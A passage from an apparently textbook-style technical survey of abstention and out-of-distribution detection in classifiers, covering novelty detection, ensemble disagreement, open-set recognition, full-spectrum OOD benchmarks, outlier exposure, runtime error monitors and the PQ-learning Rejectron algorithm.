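
In a simple enough setting, novelty detection can catch the unmarked irregular lesion. Its feature values are ordinary, but their combination is new, so a good model of how features occur *together* should give it a low density. Suppose the density model uses only the border and ink numbers, each with a variance of 0.25 within a class. The photograph then gets a Mahalanobis score of 16, as the cloudy tank did when both its features had that variance. The threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs is again about 6, so the rule refuses the photograph.

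With the other 100 numbers included, the same rule mostly fails. The threshold rises to about 127, because ordinary variation in lighting and skin tone now accounts for most of the score. The unmarked lesion scores 116 on average, and about 78% of such photographs pass. The rule fails because one surprising combination doesn't stand out among so much harmless variation, even though the density model is exactly right in this example.

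Checking each pair of features separately would raise too many false alarms. With 102 features there are 5,151 pairs, so even if each check flagged only one ordinary photograph in a thousand, an ordinary photograph would trigger about five checks on average. Checking only border against ink would avoid this, but a designer who knows to check that pair has already found the two competing hypotheses. The network must also retain both features through training. If the density model uses features from a network that has kept ink and discarded the border, the unmarked lesion looks like any benign one.

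A density model can also make the opposite error. Suppose one clinic always photographs lesions beside a ruler and under a blue lamp. The model may abstain on a photograph with the ruler and a white lamp because that combination is new, even though neither the border hypothesis nor the ink hypothesis depends on it and both give the photograph the same label.

Even a perfect density model can't help with the patient at 5.005 or an input at one of Marx and colleagues' four locations, because none of these inputs' features are rare, alone or in combination. The density of the inputs contains no information about their labels, so it can't show where hypotheses that fit the labels disagree.

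## Unseen classes that consistent hypotheses agree to mislabel

When consistent hypotheses disagreed about a lesion or a blood test, one of the available labels was correct, but none is correct for an input whose class is missing from the training labels. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it labelled "truck". Its confidence on the dogs overlapped so completely with its confidence on real trucks that no threshold could separate the two.

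A simplified case shows how every consistent hypothesis could make this mistake. Suppose all the trucks in the training photographs are tall for their width and have no sloping windscreen, while all the cars are low and have one. One hypothesis tells them apart by height relative to width, and another by the windscreen. A dog facing the camera is tall for its width and has no windscreen, so both hypotheses label it a truck.

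This is a failure of realizability. The correct rule outputs "neither" for the dog, but no hypothesis can do that with a closed label set, here only "car" and "truck". When straight lines couldn't describe a spring that snaps, a designer could add curved rules. But adding more rules for telling cars from trucks can't produce a hypothesis that is right about the dog. At best, it makes the hypotheses disagree about the dog, so that the learner defers.

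The zero-error guarantee works by elimination. When all the consistent hypotheses label an object "truck", they rule out "car", so the object is a truck, provided it must be one or the other. The hypotheses provide no evidence about whether those are the only possibilities. If the object is a dog, a person could point that out, but the learner has no reason to ask because its hypotheses agree.

### How often networks are confident about new classes

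Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three outside collections: the similar classes of ImageNet-OOD, a set of textures, and a set of plants and animals. Softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, meaning that thresholds accepting 95% of ImageNet images also accepted about two thirds of the outside images. Three other uncertainty scores also averaged above 60%. On the "striped" texture class, all the scores performed at about chance level.

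They also tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, BART's scores let through about 95% of the examples in SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. For QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, the paper reports 83% to 88% in its table but more than 92% in its text. The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, and a confident answer there may well be correct.

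All these scores come from single models, so they show that confidence-based rejection misses new classes, but not that an ensemble would miss them too. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) reports results for ordinary ensembles of five networks. When half the CIFAR-10 classes were familiar and half were new, disagreement among the networks detected the new ones with an AUROC of 0.80. That is well above chance, but a threshold that caught 95% of the new-class images would also have refused 61% of the familiar ones.

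### Why more data can make disagreement less useful

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that disagreement among plausible models does not measure novelty, because the models converge as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, they argue, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so no disagreement remains about any input, even one from an unseen class such as dogs. If disagreement measured novelty, unfamiliar inputs would no longer exist.

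A linear model shows how fast this can happen, and where it doesn't. Suppose the output is *w* times the value of one feature, plus noise with a variance of 1, and *w* has a variance of 1 before training. If *s*² is the average squared value of the feature in *n* training inputs, then for a new input where the feature equals 10, the plausible models' outputs have a variance of

100 / (1 + *n* *s*²)

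With *s*² = 1, the variance is about 1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000, although an input of 10 is as unusual as before. If the feature was always zero in training, *s*² = 0 and the variance stays at 100 regardless of the number of examples. So the models come to agree on unusual inputs made of familiar features, but keep disagreeing about features that were always zero in training. A dog may well be an input of the first kind for a network that has kept only the features that separate cars from trucks.

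In their experiment on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li, Lu and colleagues likewise used fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet and estimated a distribution over only the weights of a final linear layer. They argue that their conclusion extends to ensembles of whole networks but did not run a similar test on them, and these networks can differ in their features as well as in their last layer.

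Disagreement between hypotheses can still test which known label applies. More photographs of cars and trucks should make the hypotheses agree about which vehicles are trucks, and a learner that kept deferring on those vehicles would request labels it could already infer.

Disagreement can also shrink without the data ruling out any hypotheses. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) studied ensembles in which each member is the average of several networks. As more networks were averaged into each member, the members' predictions varied less, even far from the training data. The paper found a similar pattern in single networks as they got wider. Averaging explains the first result, because the average of ten independently varying networks has a tenth of the variance of one. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained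 networks for graph data converge to very similar functions and keep agreeing when the inputs change and the networks' errors grow, so such agreement is poor evidence even about known labels.

### Adding a "none of these" class

The obvious fix, adding a label for outsiders and training on examples of them, can work well for some unseen classes and poorly for others. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When they tested it on the remaining classes, it recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but did badly on hamsters and mice.

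The training data showed that cups and skyscrapers were outsiders, but not where the porcupine class should end. A rule that calls an input "porcupine" if it has fur or spines fits all four training classes but mislabels hamsters as porcupines. The researchers explain the pattern by similarity, since bottles resemble the outsiders in training, whereas hamsters and mice are closer to the familiar classes. Their similarity measure compares class names rather than pictures, so "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" partly because it also means the computer accessory, although the photographs show animals.

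Pretraining on a very wide range of classes is a less direct version of the same repair. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 models and found that some of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, while their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. But ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already seen the supposedly new classes. Țifrea and colleagues found that large pretrained networks detected new classes well when the data resembled their pretraining images, but poorly when the new classes were unseen types of clothing, unseen digits or unfamiliar diseases in X-rays.

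*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, concludes that neither rejecting uncertain inputs nor adding a background class is enough to handle unknown inputs. Such inputs need not look uncertain to the learner, and a background class covers only the irrelevant inputs included in training.

### Letting "none of these" apply anywhere

A designer could instead supply no examples of outsiders and let the hypotheses assign the new label to any set of inputs. For every original hypothesis *h* and every set of inputs *N*, the enlarged hypothesis set then contains a rule that outputs "none of these" on *N* and agrees with *h* everywhere else. This makes realizability much easier to satisfy, because some original hypothesis only has to be right about the inputs that belong to known classes.

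But the learner can no longer answer on any input outside the training set. Let *x* be such an input, and let *h* be any original hypothesis that fits the data.

1. If *N* is empty, the rule is just *h*, which fits the data and gives *x* a known label.
2. If *N* contains only *x*, the rule gives every training input the same label as *h*, so it also fits the data, but it outputs "none of these" for *x*.
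3. These two consistent hypotheses disagree about *x*, so the learner defers.

The same argument applies to every unseen input, including a near copy of a training photograph. Ambiguity-based deferral now blocks the same inputs as the memorising learner's novelty-based abstention.

To answer anything more, the learner needs a limit on where outsiders can be. Suppose the designer assumes that no outsider lies within a distance *r* of a training input, and removes every rule whose set *N* breaks this assumption. At a distance of *r* or more, the three steps still apply and the learner defers. Closer than *r*, no remaining rule can output "none of these", so the hypotheses agree exactly when the original ones did. The learner therefore answers only if an input passes both a distance test and a disagreement test. (The balls around training points in the Lipschitz example came from a limit on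 how fast known labels can change; this radius comes from an assumption about where unknown classes can begin.)

Of the four tank photographs, the learner answers only the near copy when *r* = 3. It abstains on the cloudy Soviet tank because the hypotheses disagree, and on the farm vehicle and the extreme tank because they are too far from the training data. It makes no mistakes, but it abstains on the extreme tank unnecessarily. Raising *r* enough to answer the extreme tank would make it mislabel the farm vehicle, which is closer to the training data.

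### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition takes an intermediate position. It requires a classifier to reject unknown classes without examples of them, but it charges a price for accepting inputs far from the data instead of forbidding it. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They measure how open a task is by counting classes:

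openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. The keyboard and porcupine experiment has 2 target classes, 4 training classes and 98 testing classes, which gives an openness of 72%. Without the cups and skyscrapers, it would be 80%. But the formula ignores how similar the classes are, and similarity decided whether the extra class worked.

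Their other measure, *open space risk*, describes the classifier. It is the fraction of the region the classifier accepts as positive that lies in *open space*, the region far from known examples. They argue that there is no good basis for giving an input in open space any particular label. They compute the risk inside a large ball that contains all the positive training examples, so that the total volume is finite.

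Suppose a single feature runs from −100 to 100, the positive examples are spread from 0 to 2, and anything more than 1 unit outside that range counts as open space. A linear classifier that accepts every value above −1 accepts a length of 101, of which 97 is open space, so its risk is 96%. If it also rejects everything above 4, it accepts a length of 5, of which 1 is open space, and the risk falls to 20%. The training examples don't require the second cut-off, which exists only because the classifier is penalized for accepting distant values.

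Scheirer and colleagues choose the classifier *f* that minimises

open space risk(*f*) + λ × training error(*f*)

A small λ lets the classifier give up some outlying positive examples to accept less open space, and a large λ makes it keep them. The paper's own method, the 1-vs-set machine, starts from a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a plane. In the paper's illustration, a plane separates dogs from birds and frogs. A raccoon falls on the dog side, so it would count as a dog however far it was from the training dogs. The 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane beyond the dogs, then moves both planes to balance the two kinds of risk.

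The second plane excludes the raccoon but doesn't surround the dogs. With two or more features, the slab between the parallel planes extends without limit in the other directions, so the machine accepts any input that is unusual only in those directions. Bendale (2016) presents OpenMax, which replaces a deep network's usual output with one that includes a probability for "unknown", and proves that OpenMax's open space risk is bounded. OpenMax computes this probability from patterns in the network's second-to-last layer, so the bound doesn't help when a new class produces the same patterns as a known one, as the dogs did with the network trained on cats.

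Open-set recognition also doesn't replace the disagreement test, because it selects one boundary and accepts the inputs inside it. If border and ink both fit the training photographs, a classifier with low open space risk can still classify by ink, and it may accept the unmarked irregular lesion because that lesion isn't far from the training data.

### Making an ensemble disagree about new classes

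A learner can also train its hypotheses to disagree about unfamiliar classes, if it has some unlabelled examples of them. Țifrea and colleagues have in mind a hospital that collects a week's X-rays, some of which may show a new disease. Their method starts from a network that already classifies the known diseases well and works as follows:

1. Pick a known label and temporarily give it to every X-ray in the unlabelled batch.
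2. Train a copy of the network on these X-rays together with the original, correctly labelled data.
3. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of familiar X-rays is at its highest.
4. Repeat with a different label for each copy, and flag the inputs on which the copies disagree most.

The third step prevents the copies from disagreeing about everything. Familiar X-rays in the batch resemble correctly labelled ones, so a wrong temporary label conflicts with the rest of the data, and networks tend to fit such labels late in training. X-rays of the new disease have no correctly labelled counterparts, so a network can fit their temporary labels sooner. If training stops between those two points, the copies agree about familiar diseases, but each copy gives the new disease the temporary label it was trained on. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network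 when the data form well-behaved clusters.

None of the copies is right about the new disease, but the learner only needs them to disagree. Each copy still fits, or nearly fits, the original data, so hypotheses that disagreed about the new class existed all along, but ordinary training didn't find enough of them.

With three networks, the method reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the split CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble of five. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, from 0.78 to 0.81. On a set of medical detection tasks, the method averaged 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best existing method. Part of the advantage comes simply from using the unlabelled batch, since a simple classifier trained to separate the batch from the training data reached 0.85 on CIFAR-10. But that classifier scored only 0.66 on CIFAR-100, so making the copies disagree also helps.

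Even at 0.89, a threshold that catches 95% of new-class images also rejects 43% of familiar ones. In the main experiments, half the images in each batch came from new classes, a favorable share, but the method also worked across a broad range of other proportions. Țifrea and colleagues say it doesn't suit real-time decisions or outliers so rare that the batch may contain none. For example, it would probably not help the first patient with a new disease.

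Encouraging disagreement at all may matter more than how strongly it is encouraged. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trained several output layers on one network to disagree and tested them on remote-sensing images. The average FPR@95 stayed between 37% and 41% across two to seven output layers and a fivefold range of weights on disagreement. Repeated runs with the same settings typically varied by 3 to 6 points, so these differences could easily be chance.

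### Combining density with disagreement

A learner that refuses an input when either test flags it should miss fewer new-class inputs than one that uses a single test, but the improvement depends on whether the tests miss the same inputs. Suppose a density test misses 40% of new-class inputs and a disagreement test misses 60%. If the misses are independent, both tests miss 24%. If the disagreement test misses every input that the density test misses, the combination still misses 40%. If each test refuses 5% of familiar inputs, the combination refuses between 5% and 10% of them.

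Li, Lu and colleagues tested the sum of a normalised Mahalanobis score and a normalised softmax score. The sum beat both scores on textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on the plants and animals. ViM, a more elaborate method that also combines features with class scores, didn't consistently beat the simple scores either.

These results are weak because the network's features determine both the distance and the softmax confidence. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, they get the same two scores, and adding the scores can't separate the dog from the cat. The sum can also miss an input that the distance test alone would have flagged, because high confidence can offset a large distance.

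But this experiment used softmax confidence rather than disagreement among hypotheses, so it doesn't settle whether a density test and a disagreement test work well together. Separately trained networks can learn different features, and one may keep a difference between dogs and cats that the others discard. A fairer experiment would combine a distance test with a test of disagreement among such networks, and the learner would refuse an input when either test flagged it.

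*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines the two ideas differently, by using a likelihood ratio to estimate how likely each part of an image is to belong to an unknown object and accounting for uncertainty in that estimate. A density model alone can't supply this ratio. The paper reports that the method is less overconfident than a standard classifier as features get farther from every known class. Estimating the ratio still requires examples of unknown objects or an assumption about them, so a poor choice could fail in the same way as cups and skyscrapers did for hamsters.

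## Changes of appearance and changes of class as triggers for abstention

Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs can keep a classifier from mislabelling examples of classes missing from its training data, but many unfamiliar inputs belong to classes it was trained on. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a cartoon of a cat and a photograph of an aeroplane. The cartoon is an example of *covariate shift*, in which inputs change in appearance or frequency while the rule that labels them stays the same. The aeroplane is an example of *semantic shift*, in which inputs come from classes absent from the training labels. Ideally, the classifier would label the cartoon "cat" and decline to label the aeroplane.

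Ambiguity-based deferral can handle the cartoon sensibly. If one consistent hypothesis recognises cats by outline and another by fur texture, they will probably disagree about a drawing in flat colours. The learner then defers, and the reply eliminates the texture hypothesis. If every consistent hypothesis relies on outline, they all correctly output "cat". But any label they agree on for the aeroplane is wrong.

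A classifier that abstains on novel inputs should accept a cartoon of a known class and refuse a photograph of an unknown class, such as an aeroplane. A single distance may not allow both. Each image can be described by two numbers, the distance of its style from the training photographs and the distance of its content from the nearest known class. If the cartoon is at (5, 0) and the aeroplane at (0, 4), adding the squares gives scores of 25 and 16, so any threshold that refuses the aeroplane also refuses the cartoon. Ignoring style gives scores of 0 and 16, and a threshold of 9 then handles both correctly. But the features of real networks mix style with content, so style is hard to ignore.

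### Counting changed appearances as familiar

Older benchmarks hid this problem because they left out images of known classes with a changed appearance, or counted them as unfamiliar. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count an image as familiar whenever its class is known, whatever it looks like. In their digits test, a network trains on handwritten digits from MNIST, and the detector also has to accept digits from postal scans and photographs of house numbers. It has to reject letters and clothing on backgrounds like MNIST's, along with textures, objects and scenes. For an object test, they matched five ImageNet classes by hand to each CIFAR-10 class, so that jeeps and cabs count as "automobile", and added corrupted copies of CIFAR-10. For a medical test, they trained on chest X-rays from one source and counted those from two others as familiar,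 and CT scans and bone X-rays as unfamiliar.

The energy score, which combines all of a network's class scores into one number, detected the letters with an AUROC of 0.997 when only MNIST digits counted as familiar. When the other digits also counted as familiar, the AUROC fell to 0.255. Those other digits made up 78% of the familiar images, so the two figures imply that a randomly chosen one got a more unusual score than a randomly chosen letter about 95% of the time.

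Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a score from style alone, using the means and standard deviations of the features in the network's first layer. On the older version of the digits test, it detected the letters with an AUROC of 0.998, slightly better than every detector they compared it with. A high AUROC on that test is therefore poor evidence that a detector responds to class.

Their own method, SEM, estimates the density of the network's final features, *p*(*x*), and of the style features, *p*(*x*ₙ), and scores familiarity as

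log *p*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*ₙ)

If style and content vary independently, the subtraction leaves only content, as in the example where the cartoon scored 0 and the aeroplane 16 when style was ignored. SEM detected the letters with an AUROC of 0.967, even with the other digits counted as familiar. On the medical test, it averaged 0.972 for the CT scans and bone X-rays, compared with 0.217 for softmax confidence. However, only 375 X-rays came from the other two sources, and all of them showed COVID-19.

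SEM did much worse on textures, objects and scenes, which are very unlike digits, with an average FPR@95 of 92.5%. Style alone would have distinguished many of these images from MNIST, but SEM subtracts that evidence. The independence assumption is also doubtful for photographs, since colour is partly evidence of class if, for example, nearly every ship in the training data is on blue water.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended full-spectrum testing to ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods. Their images with changed appearance include 10,000 with one of 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a collection with changed styles, and a newly sampled version of the ordinary test set. They report that all current approaches had significant difficulty counting these images as familiar.

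Even without them, no method was best everywhere. On new classes similar to CIFAR-10's, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.906 and softmax confidence 0.880. On the harder new classes for ImageNet, the order reversed, with 0.711 for nearest neighbour and 0.760 for softmax. (The researchers sorted ImageNet's new classes into harder and easier groups by how well detectors did on them, so low scores on the harder group are partly built in.)

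Training a network to tolerate changed appearances can also make it better at detecting new classes. AugMix distorts each training image in several ways and blends the results. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. It also raised the AUROC of ASH, a detector that trims the network's internal activations, from 0.782 to 0.822 on the harder new classes.

### Changing the class but not the appearance

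Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to change the class while keeping the appearance the same. They took new classes from ImageNet-21K because it was collected the same way as ImageNet. They then removed every class that overlaps with one in ImageNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes "ice cream". They removed all living things because ImageNet-21K's hierarchy doesn't record, for example, that cattle are herbivores. They also removed violas because labellers can't reliably tell them from violins. After 20 hours of selection by hand and a 6-hour final check, 637 classes and 31,807 images remained.

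The researchers also excluded classes for which the two kinds of shift are hard to separate. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect distinguish animals from vehicles. A cat then has a new class label, but it could also count as a familiar "animal" with a changed appearance.

They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors on three tasks. Max-Logit uses the largest class score before softmax, and ViM combines features with class scores.

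| Detector | New classes against ordinary ImageNet photographs | New classes against sketches of known classes | Wrong labels against correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

When the familiar inputs were ordinary photographs, the best of the nine detectors beat softmax confidence by only 0.009. When sketches of known classes also counted as familiar, all nine scored below 0.5, meaning they usually rated a sketch of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new one. Softmax confidence was the least affected.

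This might only mean that sketches are further from the training photographs than the new classes are. To check, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared the new classes with ImageNet-R, another collection of images with changed appearances, and measured each image's distance from ImageNet using a separate network trained without labels. At similar distances, ViM and two other detectors still flagged the changed appearances more readily than the new classes. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the network's label unchanged and its confidence at 98%. ViM rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images before the zoom, but only 62% afterwards.

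Some of the detectors' sensitivity to changes of appearance exists before training. The researchers ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks had not been trained on any images, so every AUROC should have been about 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.5 for new classes, but the detectors flagged blurred images as unusual and rated noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs.

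*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which grades both kinds of shift by degree, reports less discouraging results. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40% between the smallest and largest changes of class. They did best when the class changed a lot and the appearance only a little. GradNorm and RankFeat were exceptions and barely responded to changes of class. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results for RankFeat, whose AUROC on ImageNet was 0.51 for the harder new classes and 0.54 for the easier ones.

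### What training for refusal costs

Instead of changing the score, a designer can train the classifier itself to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. *Outlier exposure* adds a collection of outside images to the training data and penalises confident outputs on them:

loss = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over familiar images + α × average of ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *u*) over outside images

Here ℓ is the usual training penalty, *u* gives every known label the same probability, and α sets how much the outside images count. With ten classes, the penalty on an outside image is lowest when each label gets a probability of 0.1. The method doesn't add a "none of these" label, so the learner still has to abstain when its confidence is low.

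Li, Lu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. For outlier exposure, they used images from 597 ImageNet classes and an α of 0.5. It improved detection on most of six datasets of new classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look very different from photographs.

They then tested the classifiers on images of CIFAR-10's classes with a changed appearance, taken from two other photograph collections and from copies of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on these images by more than 10%. Accuracy depends only on which label the classifier ranks first, so lower confidence alone could not have caused the drop. The training must also have made the network worse at choosing between the known classes.

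Ordinary test images may reveal little of this cost. Zhang and colleagues used the same network design and the same outside images, and measured an accuracy of 94.6% with outlier exposure and 95.1% without it. Meanwhile, the AUROC on similar new classes rose from 0.880 for softmax confidence to 0.948. A designer who saw only these figures would think the method almost free. (Li, Lu and colleagues do describe the loss on ordinary images as significant.)

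The choice of outside images may explain part of the damage. If they differ from the training data in style as well as content, a network can reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence on any unusual style, including the cartoon's. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead generates outside images meant to differ in meaning, and reports strong results on a full-spectrum ImageNet test. A high AUROC on that test shows only that the detector accepts images with a changed appearance, though, and the classifier could still mislabel them.

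### Detecting errors from any cause

Since the purpose of abstaining is to avoid mistakes, some researchers want to measure that directly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, study runtime monitors, components that reject unsafe outputs while a system is in use. If *f* is the trained model and Ω(*x*) is the correct label, they define the model's scope as

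*D*_*f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

An ideal monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects every input outside it. For inputs from new classes, this is the same as novelty detection, because every known label is wrong. For other inputs, the correct decision depends on the model, so retraining the model can change which inputs the monitor should reject.

In one example, a network has an accuracy of 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Doubling the brightness of the images reduces its accuracy to 80.4%, and quadrupling it reduces accuracy to 37.9%. It isn't obvious at what point a brightened image becomes unfamiliar. Suppose a monitor perfectly separates 100 original images from 100 with doubled brightness, and rejects all the bright ones. It prevents about 20 errors, but it also discards about 80 correct labels and lets through about 6 errors on the originals.

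Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on two network designs. They paired each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets, of which three had new classes, three had changes such as blur, and three had small alterations designed to fool the network. They found that very good novelty detection can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by novelty detection doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors. Monitors also improved when the researchers fitted them without the training examples the network got wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which adopts the same target, points out that training data often contain such examples. A monitor fitted to all the training data treats them as safe.

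*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) is a large-scale comparison of confidence scores from several research fields that had each used their own tests. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall across the sources of failure it considered. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), a benchmark covering many kinds of medical image, likewise concludes that novelty detection is not a reliable proxy for catching misclassifications.

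Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that Max-Logit was slightly better than softmax confidence at separating new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs, but worse at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The two methods ranked the new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit's advantage came from rating misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, which improves novelty detection but makes errors harder to catch.

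Softmax confidence is still a weak safeguard. Its AUROC of 0.869 means that a wrong label gets higher confidence than a correct one in about 13% of pairs, and it can't catch the dogs that a network confidently labels "truck". Error-detection results also apply only to the kinds of errors tested, so a monitor can do well on blurred photographs and new animals and still fail on a change the test left out.

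### Whether to flag harmless shifts

One argument for having a learner flag only harmful shifts is that flagging harmless ones loses correct answers. Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that treating changed appearances as unfamiliar contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues add that designers build networks to give the same outputs when an image changes in harmless ways. Using those outputs to detect such changes therefore works against the design.

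The case for flagging every shift is that nobody has the correct labels when a shift occurs. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the staff can no longer use the classifier's accuracy on the old scanner's images to estimate how often it is wrong. The new images may also include a disease that the training labels lack, and a detector that doesn't flag the change of appearance could miss it.

Recent work on landing aircraft by camera keeps both kinds of check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) follows Guérin and colleagues in calling novelty detection at best a rough proxy for errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that distinguishes monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation.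 The input monitor checks whether an image plausibly comes from the intended operating environment, regardless of the model's confidence.

The paper proposes that the internal monitor discard a prediction when the features the model normally relies on are absent. This could catch a valid-looking image that gets a confident output without those features, but it would miss an image of an aeroplane that happened to produce the features of a cat.

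A system can also flag a shift without refusing every input affected by it. Suppose 2% of the images from the new scanner show an unknown disease. A specialist who reviews 150 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so the hospital could find the problem without withdrawing the classifier entirely. But if only 0.1% of the images show the disease, the chance falls to 14%. When missing a single case would be very harmful, the hospital has good reason to send every image to a specialist, unless a learned test for harmful shift can reliably pick out the ones that need review.

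## Searching unlabelled test inputs for disagreement

A hospital with a new scanner soon has hundreds of unlabelled images from it. A learner can use these images to look for a hypothesis that fits all its training data but contradicts its classifier on many of the new images. If it finds one, the training data can't show which is right about the images where they disagree, so the learner defers on those. If no such hypothesis exists and the correct rule is one of the learner's hypotheses, the classifier can't be wrong about many of the new images.

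El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy defers on an input if even one consistent hypothesis disagrees with the classifier there, but the search over unlabelled test inputs can ignore a hypothesis that disagrees with the classifier on only a few of them.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Training inputs come from a distribution *P* and test inputs from a distribution *Q*, which can be anything. The learner receives *n* labelled examples from *P* and *n* unlabelled inputs from *Q*. It outputs a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs that it is willing to answer. If *f* is the correct rule, two quantities describe the result:

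refusals on *P* = probability that an input from *P* lies outside *S*

errors on *Q* = probability that an input *x* from *Q* lies in *S* and *h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

*PQ learning* requires the sum of the two to be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every *P*, every *Q* and every correct rule in the hypothesis set.

Refusals are counted on the training distribution *P* because no general limit on refusals under the test distribution *Q* is possible. If the test inputs have nothing in common with the training inputs, the learner may have to refuse them all. But the refusal rate on *Q* can exceed the rate on *P* by at most the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If this distance is 0.1 and the learner refuses 1% of inputs from *P*, it refuses at most 11% of inputs from *Q*.

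An example with intervals on a line shows what the test inputs add. Each hypothesis labels the numbers inside some interval positive and all others negative. Suppose the positive training examples run from 40 to 60 and the nearest negative ones are 38 and 63. The correct interval must then start between 38 and 40 and end between 60 and 63. The learner can abstain in those two gaps, answer everywhere else and make no errors, without looking at any test inputs.

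Now suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, all negative. Any number between two of them could lie inside a short positive interval, so the strict rule refuses every one. But suppose the test set has 20 numbers between 57 and 58 and one number in each of 80 other gaps. The correct interval can't contain a training input, so it covers test inputs in at most one gap. A learner that refuses only the 20 numbers between 57 and 58 and answers "negative" elsewhere therefore makes at most one error.

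That gap stands out only because of the number of test inputs in it. The numbers 57.5 and 31.5 are both half a unit from the training data, and consistent hypotheses disagree about both, so neither distance nor disagreement on single inputs could have distinguished their gaps. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who finds one input that a classifier accepts and gets wrong can fill the test set with copies of it. A learner that decides which inputs to refuse before it sees the test set has no defence against this.

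### Rejectron, line by line

The Rejectron algorithm takes the labelled training examples, the unlabelled test inputs, a tolerance ε and a weight Λ, which is normally *n* + 1.

1. Train *h*, the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training examples.
2. Let *S* contain every possible input.
3. Find the hypothesis *c* with the highest score, where score(*c*) = (share of test inputs that lie in *S* and on which *c* and *h* differ) − Λ × (share of training inputs on which *c* and *h* differ).
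4. If the highest score is at most ε, stop and output *h* and *S*.
5. Otherwise, remove from *S* every input on which *c* and *h* differ, and return to step 3.

The weight keeps *c* consistent with the training data, because the penalty for differing from *h* on one training input is (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is more than *c* could gain by differing on the entire test set.

Step 3 needs only a routine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a given dataset. The learner builds an artificial dataset with Λ copies of each training example and one copy of each test input still in *S*, and gives each test input the opposite of the label that *h* assigns. The hypothesis with the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score. El-Yaniv and Wiener's lazy test adds one new input with each label in turn, whereas Rejectron adds the whole test set with the classifier's labels reversed.

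In the tank example, suppose the learner has chosen the brightness hypothesis, ε is 0.05, and 30 of 100 test photographs show Soviet tanks under cloud. If the two hypotheses agree on the other 70, the shape hypothesis scores 0.30, so Rejectron refuses all 30. If only 3 of the 100 showed such tanks, the score would be 0.03, below ε, so Rejectron would stop immediately and label all three "American". It would accept any number of farm vehicles, because the two hypotheses agree on them.

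### The two halves of the proof

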